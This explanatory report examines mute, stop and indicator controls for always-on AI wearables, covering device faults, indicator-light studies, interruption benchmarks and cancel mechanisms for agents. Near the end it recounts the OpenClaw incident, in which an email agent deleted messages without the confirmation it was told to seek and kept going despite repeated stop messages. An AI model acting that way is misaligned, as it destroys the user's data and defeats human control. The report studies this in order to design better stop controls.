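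The activity log wrongly attributed every recording to the wake phrase, an error that can mislead an owner about the cause of a fault. Russakovskii didn't believe the log, and told Google that the speaker seemed extremely sensitive to nearby sounds. Google collected the speaker that same evening and within two days traced the fault to the touch panel, which was registering what the company called "phantom" touches.

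Google released an update on 7 October that made the Mini ignore every long press on top, real or phantom. Google also deleted the recordings that long presses had created since 4 October. It said on its support page that the problem affected only Minis given out at launch events and that pre-ordered ones were unaffected.

Even so, on 11 October Google permanently removed all the touch functions on top of every Mini. In a statement published by Android Police (2017), the company mentioned only "a few reports" and a wish to give people peace of mind. In December, Android Police (2017) reported the more practical reason that Google could not tell which speakers would record by mistake. This is hard to reconcile with the support page's assurance to pre-order customers, but it explains why Google disabled the panel on working speakers too.

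Google's fix for the faulty touch activation also stopped owners from tapping to silence an alarm or pause music, and Google told them to use their voices instead. Those functions returned in December as a long press on the side of the speaker, though MacRumors (2017) noted that touch still could not start a spoken request. Google's current help page for this model lists holding the left side as the way both to stop an alarm and to turn the volume down, and at least one of these is presumably a mistake.

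If starting and stopping had used separate sensors, Google could have disabled one and kept the other. Phantom touches are a more serious problem for a wearable that uses one touch panel to switch recording on and off, because they could start and stop recording at random, and sweat and rain make them more likely.

### Push-to-talk instead of an off switch

A push-to-talk device avoids the problem of switching the microphone off by keeping it off until the wearer presses something. Button, a clip-on assistant from the former Apple engineers Chris Nolet and Ryan Burgoyne, works this way. They say in Y Combinator's *Button Computer* that the wearer presses the device to talk and gets an instant response. It costs $179 and is planned to ship in December, according to Particle.news' *Ex-Apple Engineers Launch $179 ‘Button’ AI Wearable With Push-to-Talk Privacy*. In a demonstration for WIRED,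 pressing the device also interrupted a spoken answer.

It is unclear how far Button relies on a moving part. Notebookcheck's *Button Computer promises to complete tasks in 0.5 seconds* describes the microphones as turning on when someone touches the front. If the front is a touch surface, a fault like the Home Mini's could turn on the microphones without the wearer knowing.

Push-to-talk devices also differ in how a recording ends. Cue, a small remote control for AI assistants, has a button that the user holds to talk. Its maker, Flic, promises that the microphone path is off once the button is released, so the user doesn't have to remember a separate stop command. A second button can cancel a request. But Flic also assigns different assistants to different gestures, including a press, a double press, a hold and swipes in four directions, which brings back the collisions that a simpler control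 would avoid.

A wearer who starts meeting notes on Meta's Muse Charm has to remember to end them. 720 The Voice's *Meta Launches Muse Charm AI Device For $299* (2026) lists a touchscreen among the device's features. A screen can label its commands, which a bare button can't, but the wearer has to look at it.

Push-to-talk devices miss anything the wearer didn't know in advance was worth recording. A wearer who told a colleague at lunch that they needed to send Priya the budget would get no reminder unless they had pressed the button first. The design also rules out a searchable record of the whole day, which is the Limitless Pendant's main selling point. Every request needs a free hand, and hold-to-talk keeps that hand occupied until the wearer finishes speaking.

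9to5Mac accepts that having to press Button to activate it solves the privacy problem of always-on devices, but sees no reason why it isn't simply a phone app. Its main advantage over an app may be that a wearer can find a clip on a shirt by feel faster than they can unlock a phone, which is a modest benefit for $179. Still, push-to-talk is probably better than always-on listening for people who mainly want to ask questions, since they lose little by having the microphone off the rest of the time.

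### Who needs a control they can feel

A spoken "stop" is useless to someone who can't speak at that moment or whose speech the device doesn't recognise. For *SpeechLess*, Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses for at least six hours a day for a week, keep a log and give an interview at the end. Six found it cumbersome to keep repeating the wake phrase, "Hey Meta", and several tapped the side of the glasses instead. Participants also avoided speaking to the glasses in libraries, lectures and offices, even when they wanted help. One wanted to look something up in class but couldn't without disturbing everyone.

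Kim and colleagues report that nine participants held back from speaking, but only eight people took part, so their counts are best read as approximate. The participants were researchers, software engineers and students, and they complained about making requests, not about stopping the assistant. Still, someone who won't whisper a question during a lecture would also hesitate to tell a talking pendant to be quiet there.

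Rescue workers have different reasons to want a manual control. For *Rescue Operators' Perspectives on KIRETT Wearable Technology*, Nadeem, Zenkert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 rescue workers in Siegen, Germany, about a wrist-worn assistant that suggests treatment steps. Before the interviews, they worked in pairs on a medical dummy, using the assistant's software on a touchscreen tablet. They tried the wrist-worn hardware only afterwards.

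Seven of the 14 favoured adding voice control but also raised problems with it. The device would have to pick out commands from background noise and the crew's conversations with one another and the patient. Patients might also worry if they heard the device discuss their condition. Many wanted both voice and touch, so they could choose whichever suited the situation. They also asked for a vibration or visible signal to confirm each press, and for a device that is easy to disinfect. A sealed touch or squeeze sensor would be easier to clean than a slide switch with a slot.

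These were opinions about a voice control that nobody in the study had used. They support having two ways to give a command, but they can't show which is faster or more reliable in an ambulance.

The best evidence on speech that devices don't recognise comes from *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (DeVries, Okosi and colleagues, 2026). Twenty deaf and hard-of-hearing people who use spoken English or were interested in using speech with voice assistants each tried three ways of giving ten commands to an Amazon Echo Show, a speaker with a screen. They spoke normally, spoke to a researcher in another room who repeated the words to the Echo, and chose from options that a language model generated on a tablet.

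Alexa made no recognition errors with half of the participants, which surprised them and the researchers. Eight others had word error rates between 0.61% and 30.91%. Alexa recognised nothing the remaining two said, and they often could not get past the wake word. A spoken stop command would have failed every time for these two, which an average error rate would not show.

Touch was not a clear improvement overall. It scored 63.5 on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, against 59.6 for participants' own speech and 62.5 for the repeated speech, and the differences were not statistically significant. Touch was the easiest method for 45% of participants and their own speech for 35%, but more than half responded negatively to touch as an alternative to speech. Some disliked the delay of about two seconds, and many wanted a hands-free method, such as sign language, for when they were cooking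 or otherwise busy.

Unlike a menu on a tablet, a button on a pendant would need no browsing and could respond at once. But one of the nine buttons in the tablet's grid was always a stop button, which people could press to interrupt music, timers and other actions. One participant asked afterwards what it had been for. The button sent the command "Alexa stop", and the tablet normally delivered commands by playing them aloud, so the button probably still depended on the Echo hearing the command correctly. For a wearer whom the assistant can't understand, a stop button has to act on the device directly, and the wearer has to know what it does before they need it.

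## Lights, sounds and vibrations that show the device's state

An off control is only useful if the wearer knows it worked. Someone who presses Bee's button through a jacket may have stopped a recording or started one, and the button feels the same either way. A state indicator is a light, sound or vibration that shows whether the device is recording, muted or off. Bystanders need one even more, since they have no app to check.

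### Wired and software-driven indicators

The simplest wired indicator is a light on the microphone's power line, which comes on whenever the microphone has power. A light that means "muted" must instead come on only when the microphone has no power. Amazon says the Echo's circuit can power either the red light or the microphones, but never both. Software can't make either kind of light show the wrong state, but a broken LED can.

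When software controls the indicator light, the firmware uses separate instructions to stop the audio and change the light. If it turns off the recording light and then crashes before it stops the audio, the device looks off while the microphone is still live. An attacker could cause the same mismatch. A phone app that changes its mute icon as soon as the wearer taps it can also show the device as muted when the Bluetooth connection has dropped and the command never arrived.

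*Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack on the firmware of older Mac laptops that captured video without turning on the webcam light. According to the paper, most webcam lights share an electrical connection with the camera, but software controls some of them. It adds that many people wrongly believe nobody can disable the light without attacking the hardware.

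A light wired to the microphone shows only that the microphone has power, not where the sound goes. Some physical indicators are not tied to the microphone, such as Candid Mic's colour patch, which runs on its own photodiodes.

A designer also has to decide which state the light indicates. If it lights up only during recording, a broken LED makes a recording device look off. Lighting up only when muted is safer in this respect, because a broken LED then makes a muted device look as if it is recording. But bystanders get no warning of recording unless they already know that an unlit device is listening. Lighting both states in different colours avoids this but uses more battery power.

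Amazon requires a mute light on hands-free products that other manufacturers build with Alexa. According to Amazon's *AVS UX Attention System*, the light must be red, be used only to show that the microphones are off, and be visible at a glance from anywhere a person might talk to the product, which means from 3 metres away for a typical smart speaker. Amazon also reviews the circuit that controls the light. The product has to cut power to its microphones when muted, unless it needs them for something besides Alexa. That exception could cover many earpieces, which use the same microphones for phone calls.

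### What the colours mean

Makers of wearables have not settled on a common code. The table compares their instructions for six devices.

| Device | Recording or active | Muted or not recording | Meaning of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitless Pendant | White | No white light | Solid: recovery mode. Flashing: an error |
| Bee Pioneer | Green | No light | None in the current guide |
| Fieldy | Solid white, unless the wearer disables it | Blinking white, also when storage is full | Low battery |
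| Echo Frames (2nd generation) | Cyan and blue while Alexa is active | Red | Microphones off, or an error |
| Smart Glasses with Alexa (3rd generation) | Blinking cyan and blue while Alexa is active | Fading red | Fading: muted. Solid: power off. Blinking: an error |
| Meta's AI glasses | Blinking white for photos and video | No blinking white light | None for recording |

The same color can mean different things, even on one device. According to Amazon's *Understanding Lights on Echo Frames (2nd Generation) and Smart Glasses with Alexa*, one red light on the Echo Frames shows that the microphones are off, while a red status light means either that they are turning off or that there is an error. Green means recording on Bee and a full battery on Limitless, while Amazon's *Indicators for Alexa+ on Echo Devices with a Screen* lists it as the indicator for a call in progress.

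The meaning of Bee's light may have reversed. In July 2025, ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always listening* reported that the light glowed red when the device was muted and stayed off during recording. In 2026, Amazon described a green light during recording, and according to Bee's own guide, the light goes off when the device stops listening. If the 2025 and 2026 accounts were both right when published, an unlit light used to mean that Bee was recording and now means that it isn't.

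Makers also differ on whether wearers can turn off the recording light. In *How should I tell people that the Pendant is recording?*, Liou says that Limitless wearers can dim the light but can't turn it off. She also suggests that they ask permission out loud, which works even if nobody sees the light, and offer to share the transcript. According to Fieldy's *LED System Manual*, wearers can disable the recording light but not the light that blinks when the device is muted. With the recording light disabled, the device is dark while it records. Fieldy tells wearers who want it muted and dark to switch it off.

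A bystander who knows the light signals on Meta's glasses could misread those on a Fieldy. Meta's signals are the ones a stranger is most likely to know. The company sold 7 million pairs in 2025 and is advertising on billboards and social media to teach the public how to recognise recording, as Capelouto (2026) reported in *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*. A blinking white light means recording on Meta's glasses but muted on a Fieldy, which shows a steady white light while recording. The bystander might therefore see a Fieldy's steady light and conclude that the device is on but not recording. If the wearer mutes it when she starts to talk about her health, she might see the light blink and think that recording has begun.

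The wearer can misread the same light. Fieldy blinks white both when it is muted and when its storage is full, so someone who relies on it to remember things could think they had muted it when it had run out of storage. Pressing the button also makes it blink white. Fieldy's *LED Indicator Guide* lists one blink if the device is connected to the phone and three if it is disconnected, and a wearer who expects the button to mute the device could mistake either signal for confirmation that it is muted.

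Limitless avoids this confusion by giving each fault its own pattern. Liou lists five kinds of flashing red, including ten blinks for full memory, four for a temperature outside the safe range and a slow "breathing" red for microphones that failed to start. The wearer has to learn these patterns, and few will count blinks on their own chest during a conversation.

### Whether people notice and understand the lights

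Owners often don't know what their devices' lights mean. Kunchay and Abdullah (2021), in *Assessing Effectiveness and Interpretability of Light Behaviors in Smart Speakers*, surveyed 1,006 smart-speaker users in seven countries and found that, on average, they correctly identified only 37% of the light signals. Bystanders who have never owned the product would presumably do worse.

People also have to notice the light. The owner of the faulty Home Mini missed its flashing lights. The best measurements of how often this happens come from webcam experiments by Portnoff and colleagues. They told 98 people that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each participant read, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a video on a laptop, and at some point the webcam recorded for ten seconds with its blue light on. The webcam did the same while they filled in a paper questionnaire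 in front of the laptop.

The researchers later asked participants whether anything unexpected had happened. For the computer task, 28% mentioned the light or the webcam, and nobody did for the paper task. When the researchers offered a list of possible events, 45% picked the light for the computer task and 5% for the paper task. The webcam footage supports these higher figures. Among the 94 people who allowed the researchers to use it, 49% looked at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper task.

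The paper task is closer to a conversation over lunch, because the light is nearby but people have no reason to look at it. But a pendant's light stays on for hours, which gives people more time to notice it and to get used to it.

People who noticed the light did not always report that the webcam was recording. Of the 44 who picked the light for the computer task, 20 did not also pick "the webcam began recording", though some may not have realised that they could choose both.

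In a second experiment with 81 people, the researchers added a large red camera symbol that flashed across the screen. During a video, 93% of those who got the symbol noticed it, compared with 41% who noticed the ordinary light. But the symbol group was no more likely to report that the webcam was recording (25%, against 38% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant). In a pilot test, blinking the light once every two seconds did not help significantly.

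Evidence from wearables is less direct. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025) analysed YouTube videos of people using smart glasses and headsets. In these videos, users complained that the light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses was hard to notice by day, and many bystanders did not know what it was for because it wasn't the familiar blinking red. Meta claims in *Privacy, built in every pair* that it tested the light extensively so that it would be visible in daylight, but gives no detection rates.

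*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a survey in mainland China of 293 people who answered as bystanders and 232 who answered as wearers or potential wearers of camera glasses. Only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers considered the glasses' indicator lights sufficient. About four in ten bystanders made each of these complaints: the lights were too small, wearers could cover them, they disappeared in bright surroundings, and they meant nothing to people who didn't know the product.

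The survey collected opinions from respondents who had just seen photographs showing where the light was and an explanation of what it meant. More than 80% had a degree. A stranger in a café wouldn't have been given this information, so the survey may overstate how well the lights work.

Nobody seems to have measured how often bystanders notice the light on an always-on pendant. Research on smart glasses has a similar gap. The review *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) notes that one study of wearers gathered their experiences and their accounts of bystanders but did not measure detection rates.

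### Tampering with recording lights

Some wearers don't want bystanders to notice that they are recording. One user in the YouTube study liked how "sneaky" the glasses were, and others have covered or destroyed the recording light. Meta at first relied on its terms of service and a sensor to prevent this. In a statement quoted in a Gizmodo article about a $60 modification, the company said that tampering with the light broke those terms and that the glasses would notify a wearer who covered it.

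Meta's second-generation glasses already disabled the camera when something covered the light, and in July 2026 Meta extended the check so that they would also do so if they detected that someone had tampered with the light or destroyed it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In August, Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) explained that the glasses still checked the light only when a recording began. Meta started rolling out a fix for this gap.

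Capelouto reported that by September Meta had disabled the cameras on thousands of glasses. The company estimated that owners had tampered with less than 0.1% of pairs sold, though it can presumably count only tampering its software detects. Alex Himel, Meta's vice-president for wearables, called the effort "a little bit of a cat and mouse game" and did not expect it to end.

These measures do little for audio. A pair of glasses with a disabled camera still works as Bluetooth headphones, and Meta describes the light as a signal for photos and video. A pendant maker could apply the same idea to the microphone by blocking recording if the light's circuit is broken. Detecting tape over the light would be harder, because a scarf also blocks it. A pendant that stopped recording whenever its light was covered would stop each time the wearer put on a coat over it.

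According to PPC Land, Senate Bill 1130, a US state bill introduced in February 2026, would make it a crime to disable the indicator light on a wearable recording device used inside a place of business, or to sell technology for doing so. Repeat violations could cost up to $10,000. Such a law would need to address products like Fieldy, which let the wearer turn off the recording light in the settings.

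### Sound and vibration

An earpiece or a pendant worn under a coat needs a signal that the wearer doesn't have to see. Sound can reach the wearer and bystanders at once. Amazon's rules for hands-free Alexa products require a sound whenever someone turns the microphones on or off, even if Alexa is talking. The rules also forbid manufacturers from letting users disable that sound. On Bee, the beep that confirms voice mode comes from the phone, so a wearer whose phone is in another room won't hear it.

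Background noise easily drowns out the faint shutter click of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, according to Tom's Guide's *Smart glasses vs. regular glasses*. A spoken command may warn bystanders better. *VueBuds* (2026), a paper on earbuds with cameras, cites earlier research in which bystanders recognised a discreet tap on smart glasses as the start of a recording only when they also heard the wearer speak.

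In the *Mind the Gap* survey, 72% of bystanders and 59% of wearers favoured adding sound alerts, though they had only imagined living with the sounds. A chime at the start of a meeting warns everyone in the room, but someone who arrives ten minutes later misses it. Repeating it every minute would fix that but would mean 960 chimes in a 16-hour day.

*In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024) followed 15 wearers of camera glasses, nine of them new to the product, through a 14-day diary study. The wearers wanted conspicuous indicators so that others would know about the recording, but also wanted less noticeable ones to avoid attracting attention. A chime makes this conflict worse because it interrupts people who would never have looked at the light. In the Chinese survey, 60% of wearers favoured simply telling people, compared with 35% of bystanders.

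One way to avoid disturbing everyone in the room is to send the alert to bystanders' phones. In *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality*, Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025) asked eight people to design indicators for bystanders who are distracted or looking elsewhere, then had seven others rate written descriptions of the designs. Participants rated purely visual designs poorly when the bystander was distracted, even though these used a large screen across the front of the headset rather than a small light. For private situations, they preferred combinations such as light, sound and a phone alert.

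The researchers calculated that they needed 28 participants, so seven ratings are enough to suggest ideas but too few to rank them. Phone alerts would also need device makers and phone makers to agree on a common signal, and they wouldn't reach anyone without a compatible phone.

Vibration avoids the social drawback because only the wearer feels it, but for the same reason it can't inform bystanders. It was one of the signals the rescue workers in Siegen asked for. One pulse could mean "muted" and two "live". This works better in a wristband than in a pendant, because the wearer may not feel a pendant's pulse through a thick jumper. A wearer who misses or forgets the pulse also needs a way to repeat it without changing the setting, such as a gesture.

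If the firmware triggers the vibration as soon as it registers a press, the wearer learns only that the press registered, not that the microphone is muted. The vibration would be more informative if the firmware first checked that the microphone had stopped sending data. That check still runs in software, so a wearer who distrusts the software needs a wired light or a hardware switch whose position they can feel.

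## Stopping speech and tasks already under way

Muting only stops new sound from coming in, so speech, replies and background tasks already under way each need their own control.

### Speech, replies and background tasks

Suppose a pendant with a speaker starts reading an email aloud in a meeting. A server has turned the text into speech, and a phone is passing the sound to the pendant over Bluetooth. The phone and the pendant each hold some of the sound in a queue to prevent gaps when the connection is weak. To go quiet, the pendant only has to switch off its amplifier (the circuit that drives the speaker) and empty its queue. This takes milliseconds and needs no connection. If the pendant instead sends a stop request to the phone or the server, it keeps playing until the request gets through and its own queue runs out.

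The server may still be generating the rest of the reply. Language models usually generate text faster than a voice can read it aloud, so the server may be several sentences ahead. To end the reply, a stop signal has to travel from the pendant through the phone to the program running the model. If it doesn't arrive, the rest of the reply may appear as a notification, or start playing once the amplifier is back on. The system may also add the unheard text to the session context as if the wearer had heard it.

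A background task is harder to stop than speech. When a wearer asks for a restaurant booking, the server typically hands the job to a separate process, called a worker, which has access to the wearer's email, calendar or payment card. A stop signal has to identify the right task and reach the worker before its next step. It can't undo a step that another company has already completed, such as a card payment.

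| What is under way | Where it runs | Most direct way to end it | If the wearer only mutes the microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | The pendant | Switch off the amplifier and empty the queue | The pendant talks to the end |
| A reply being generated | A server | Tell the program running the model to cancel | The reply arrives and plays |
| A background task | A server and other companies' systems | Stop the worker and withdraw its access to accounts | The task continues |

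### How barge-in works

Barge-in means interrupting an assistant by speaking while it is speaking. The device first has to remove its own voice from the sound at the microphone. It keeps a copy of what it sends to the speaker, estimates how that sound changes on its way to the microphone, and subtracts the estimate. This is difficult on a pendant, where the speaker is a few centimetres from the microphone and the wearer's mouth is much further away. A scarf falling over the case also changes the echo, and the device takes a moment to adjust its estimate. If the device removes too little, the assistant's own voice can interrupt it. If it removes too much, it also removes part of the wearer's speech and can miss a short command such as "stop".

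Next, the software has to decide whether the remaining sound is speech, whether it comes from the wearer, and whether the wearer means to interrupt. People often say "mm-hm" or "right" while they listen, which researchers call backchannelling. Waiting for a second or third word makes mistakes less likely, but the assistant then takes longer to stop. On an always-on pendant, the voice may also belong to a colleague who is talking to someone else.

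Once the software detects an interruption, it stops playback and signals the server to stop generating. The server should also remove the unplayed part of the reply from its record of the conversation. Otherwise the model may later refer to something the wearer never heard, such as a train time. *TASTE2* (2026) describes a speech model that stores the dialogue as text aligned with the sound, so it can cut the text exactly where the spoken reply ended.

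TASTE2 is one of a growing number of full-duplex models, which can listen while they speak. Some of these models control when they stop speaking, without a separate detector. This can help them distinguish an interruption from a "mm-hm", but it means that stopping unwanted speech depends on the same large model that is producing it.

### How quickly speech models stop

*M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant measurements. It tested seven English and two Japanese full-duplex models by playing them one side of a conversation and timing how long each kept talking after the person interrupted.

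In casual English conversation, the six models with enough cases for a usable figure averaged between 1.0 and 2.1 seconds. In question answering, all seven English models took between 1.3 and 2.9 seconds. The Japanese models took between 2.0 and 2.7 seconds across the two settings. At 150 words a minute, a common speaking rate, two seconds of speech is five words.

A model called Moshi stopped sooner in conversation, after 1.0 seconds compared with 2.1 for PersonaPlex, which builds on Moshi. In question answering, PersonaPlex was faster, at 1.3 seconds compared with 2.3. The conversations were recordings of real people and the questions were synthetic speech, so the type of voice, as well as the type of talk, may have affected the ranking.

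Some models stopped quickly because they stopped for almost anything. A version of Moshi with extra training fell silent 1.1 seconds after an interruption and 1.3 seconds after an "mm-hm". PersonaPlex kept talking for 4.1 seconds after an "mm-hm", about twice as long as after an interruption. The Moshi version would better suit a wearer trying to silence a pendant in a meeting, but not someone listening to directions while a friend chats beside them.

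These times are probably optimistic for a wearable. Fukuda and colleagues fed recordings straight into the models, so there was no echo, rustling clothes or Bluetooth delay. They also counted a model as having stopped if it simply reached the end of its reply. They measured only stopping times, so their results don't include a rate of missed interruptions.

Full-Duplex-Bench, a test that Lin and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to measuring misses. It includes 200 interruptions, according to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), and counts how often a model takes its turn afterwards. *D2* (2026) reports a score of 99.5%, or about one miss in 200, for a model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. The model's average delay was between 0.40 and 0.57 seconds, depending on how finely it divided the sound. BayLing-Duplex scored 100%, but its average delay was 5.19 seconds.

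That five-second delay is measured to the start of the model's next reply, not to the point where it stops talking. In tests by Fukuda and colleagues, BayLing-Duplex stopped talking after about 1.7 seconds. The two teams used different recordings, but the comparison suggests that the model was silent for much of the five seconds, which is what someone saying "stop" wants.

A later version of the test, v1.5, could give a bad score to a model that obeyed "stop" perfectly by going silent. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) explains that v1.5 sorts a model's behaviour after an interruption into four types. "Resume" means the model ignored the person and carried on, which is a missed interruption. "Respond", the preferred result, means it addressed what the person said. Silence falls under "unknown", along with irrelevant output.

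*EchoChain* (2026) criticises both versions for testing when a model yields but not whether its next reply takes the interruption into account. A test of a stop command would have to check that the assistant stays quiet afterwards. Version 1.5 does include a third person talking to the user and background speech while the model is talking, both of which an always-on pendant would constantly encounter.

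### VoiceGuard's local stop word

A spoken stop can bypass the language model. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a voice-controlled robotic arm mounted on a wheelchair. To ask for a cup, the user says "Hey Rudi" and then makes the request. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model running on a server, turns the speech into a structured command. A rule-based program then runs five checks on the command, including whether the target is visible and whether the arm's speed and reach stay within limits. If the command passes, a model trained for that movement controls the arm.

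An always-on detector on a nearby laptop recognises "stop" and "pause" and signals the arm's controller directly. It doesn't need the network or a language model, so the commands should still work if either fails. The rule-based program also rejects new commands while an interruption is active.

In 20 trials, someone said "stop" as the arm approached its target, and the arm halted every time. The median delay from the end of the word to the arm's last movement was 210 milliseconds. The rest of the system was less reliable, handling 55 of 60 spoken commands correctly and completing 16 of 20 deliveries. Recognising one fixed word is much easier than interpreting an open request, which is a good reason to give the stop command its own detector.

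A pendant could use a similar detector to switch off its amplifier, but VoiceGuard is weak evidence for how well this would work. Lab members, not wheelchair users, did the tests at a fixed tray, and 20 trials are too few to establish a low failure rate. The detector was stopping an arm's movement, not speech, so it didn't have to detect "stop" over the assistant's own voice. It also ran on a laptop, which has far more power to spare than a pendant.

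Xiao and Cossovich don't report how often the arm halted when nobody had told it to. False stops would matter on a pendant worn all day, since people say "stop" in many ordinary sentences. A maker could limit the problem by running the detector only while the assistant is speaking or carrying out a task, though a bystander might still say the word then. Interrupting the assistant's speech by mistake is usually a small nuisance, so a sensitive detector would be a reasonable choice for stopping speech.

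A local detector can't stop a background task the way it can stop speech, because the signal has to cross the network to reach the server. Someone whose speech the detector doesn't recognise would need a button.

### How many words get out

The delay that matters to a wearer begins when the assistant starts saying something unwanted. It includes the time the wearer takes to notice the speech, reach the control and operate it, and the time the device takes to respond.

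The estimates below assume that the assistant speaks 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second, and that the wearer takes 1.5 seconds to notice and decide to act. Reaching a pendant outside the clothes takes 1 second, and a short press and the device's response take 0.1 seconds each. Saying "stop" takes 0.4 seconds. Getting out a phone, unlocking it and finding the right button takes 8 seconds, and the signal takes another 0.5 seconds. These figures are round guesses. Only the delays for VoiceGuard and the full-duplex models were measured, and neither was measured on a wearable.

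| Way of stopping | Working, in seconds | Total | Words spoken before silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop", with a local detector as fast as VoiceGuard's | 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 | 2.1 | About 5 |
| Interrupting a full-duplex model in English conversation | 1.5 + 1.0 to 2.1 | 2.5 to 3.6 | 6 to 9 |
| One short press | 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 2.7 | About 7 |
| Two-second hold | 1.5 + 1.0 + 2.0 + 0.1 | 4.6 | About 12 |
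| Phone app | 1.5 + 8.0 + 0.5 | 10.0 | About 25 |
| Ten-second hold | 1.5 + 1.0 + 10.0 + 0.1 | 12.6 | About 32 |

If stopping the assistant takes a ten-second hold instead of a short press, it speaks about 25 more words before it stops. That is enough to say, "Your test results are back and the clinic wants you to call today about the second scan, and your landlord has replied about the rent."

With a short press, the wearer spends 2.5 of the 2.7 seconds noticing and reaching for the button. A faster processor would save almost no time, but moving the button out from under a coat could stop the assistant several words sooner. If the firmware waits 0.4 seconds for a possible second press, the assistant says one more word.

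Makers require a long hold to prevent accidental shutdowns, which also helps when a frozen device has to be forced off. But the device could stop talking as soon as the button is pressed, and switch off only if the user keeps holding the button.

### The OpenClaw email deletions

An assistant that is slow to stop a background task keeps taking actions, not just talking. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an autonomous agent she was running on a Mac mini. It had worked well on a small test inbox, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She then let it work on her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting emails without asking.

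Yue sent stop messages from her phone, but the deletions continued. *Meta's AI Safety Director Couldn't Stop a Rogue Agent* lists three messages: "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on X, adding that she had to run to the Mac mini (Fortune, 2026). In a screenshot quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

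These accounts all depend on Yue's own posts and screenshots. One puts the loss at 200 emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) refers to "hundreds", but its summary is AI-generated and adds no independent evidence. There is little reason to doubt Yue, who was publicising an embarrassing mistake, but it is less clear what went wrong inside the agent.

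Yue suspected that the agent lost the instruction to confirm during compaction, in which an agent compresses its earlier conversation to make room for more. The real inbox was much bigger than the test one, which could have triggered compaction. Another user suggested that instructions to "be proactive" were the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply that she had deleted every such instruction she could find, but might have missed something.

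Compaction is a weaker explanation for why the stop messages failed, because they arrived after the deletions began. The program may have held the messages in a queue until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have read them and carried on. The agent later told Yue, "I violated it", but this doesn't show which happened, because language models can produce a plausible confession from the text of a conversation without any record of why they acted.

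In either case, the stop messages took the same route as ordinary instructions and worked only if the agent followed them. Yue could kill the processes without the agent's cooperation because she had access to the Mac mini. A wearer has no such access when a background task runs on a company's server, so the company has to provide a way to stop the task that doesn't depend on the agent.

### What a cancel command does

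Companies that run AI agents often build them on platforms with their own cancel commands. Developer instructions from several platforms show how much "cancel" can vary.

Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* calls cancellation "cooperative", meaning that the command requests a stop but the agent may already have finished. *Stop Task*, from the agent platform Xpander, describes a command that signals the worker and marks the task as stopped, although the worker may take a few seconds to detect the signal. An app built on this command could show "stopped" while an email was still going out, like a recording light that goes off before the recording ends. Repeating the command on a stopped task does nothing, which suits a panicking wearer.

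AgentScope's *Interrupt Agent* explains how to interrupt an agent while the model is running or while the agent is using a tool. The conversation is left in a consistent state and resumes when a new message arrives. This works well in a chat window, where messages arrive only when someone types them. An always-on pendant could treat the next sentence it picks up as a new message and resume, so it would need to wait for a deliberate action before resuming.

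Cancelling is easiest when the agent hasn't changed anything outside its own workspace. On the coding platform Replit, cancelling a task discards the unfinished work and leaves the main version of the software unchanged, according to Replit's *Task lifecycle*. Cancelling can't undo emails the agent has already sent, because each message takes effect as soon as it goes out.

Restarting a half-finished task can repeat steps that were already completed. SAS's *Stop Task Execution*, a guide to marketing software, warns that re-running a stopped mailing sends it to everyone, including people who already received it. If a wearer stopped an assistant after it had sent three of eight meeting invitations and later told it to try again, three colleagues could get duplicates. To avoid this, the assistant needs to record each completed step and tell the wearer what it has already sent.

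### Emergency stops on machines

Factory engineers face similar problems with machines that stop halfway through a job. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

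An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency-stop functions, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function. The stop must stay in force until a person deliberately resets the control. Releasing or resetting the control must not restart the machine; it only allows someone to restart it with a separate command. Under the standard, an emergency stop is a backup to guards and other protections, not a replacement for them.

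Neither standard covers a pendant, which has no dangerous moving parts, but the rule about restarting would be useful on one. Amazon's guidance for Alexa buttons conflicts with that rule because interrupted playback can resume by itself. VoiceGuard is closer to the rule because it rejects new commands while an interruption is active.

Category 0 suits speech, since cutting off a sentence rarely does harm. It also suits a reply that the server is still generating, as long as the server removes the unheard part from the session context.

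A background task needs something closer to category 1. If the server kills a worker abruptly, it might leave a payment without a booking, or a cancelled flight without a replacement. In a controlled stop, the worker would start nothing new, finish or reverse its current step, and record what it had done. The server would then withdraw its access to the wearer's accounts, the equivalent of cutting the power. Category 2 would leave that access in place, which is fine for a pause while the wearer checks a detail, but not if the wearer thinks the agent has gone wrong.

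A controlled stop can fail because it relies on the faulty software to stop itself. OpenClaw might have ignored a request to finish up just as it ignored Yue's messages. A separate program should therefore enforce a deadline. If the worker hasn't confirmed that it has stopped within, say, five seconds, the program would kill it and withdraw its access, even if this leaves problems to fix afterwards.

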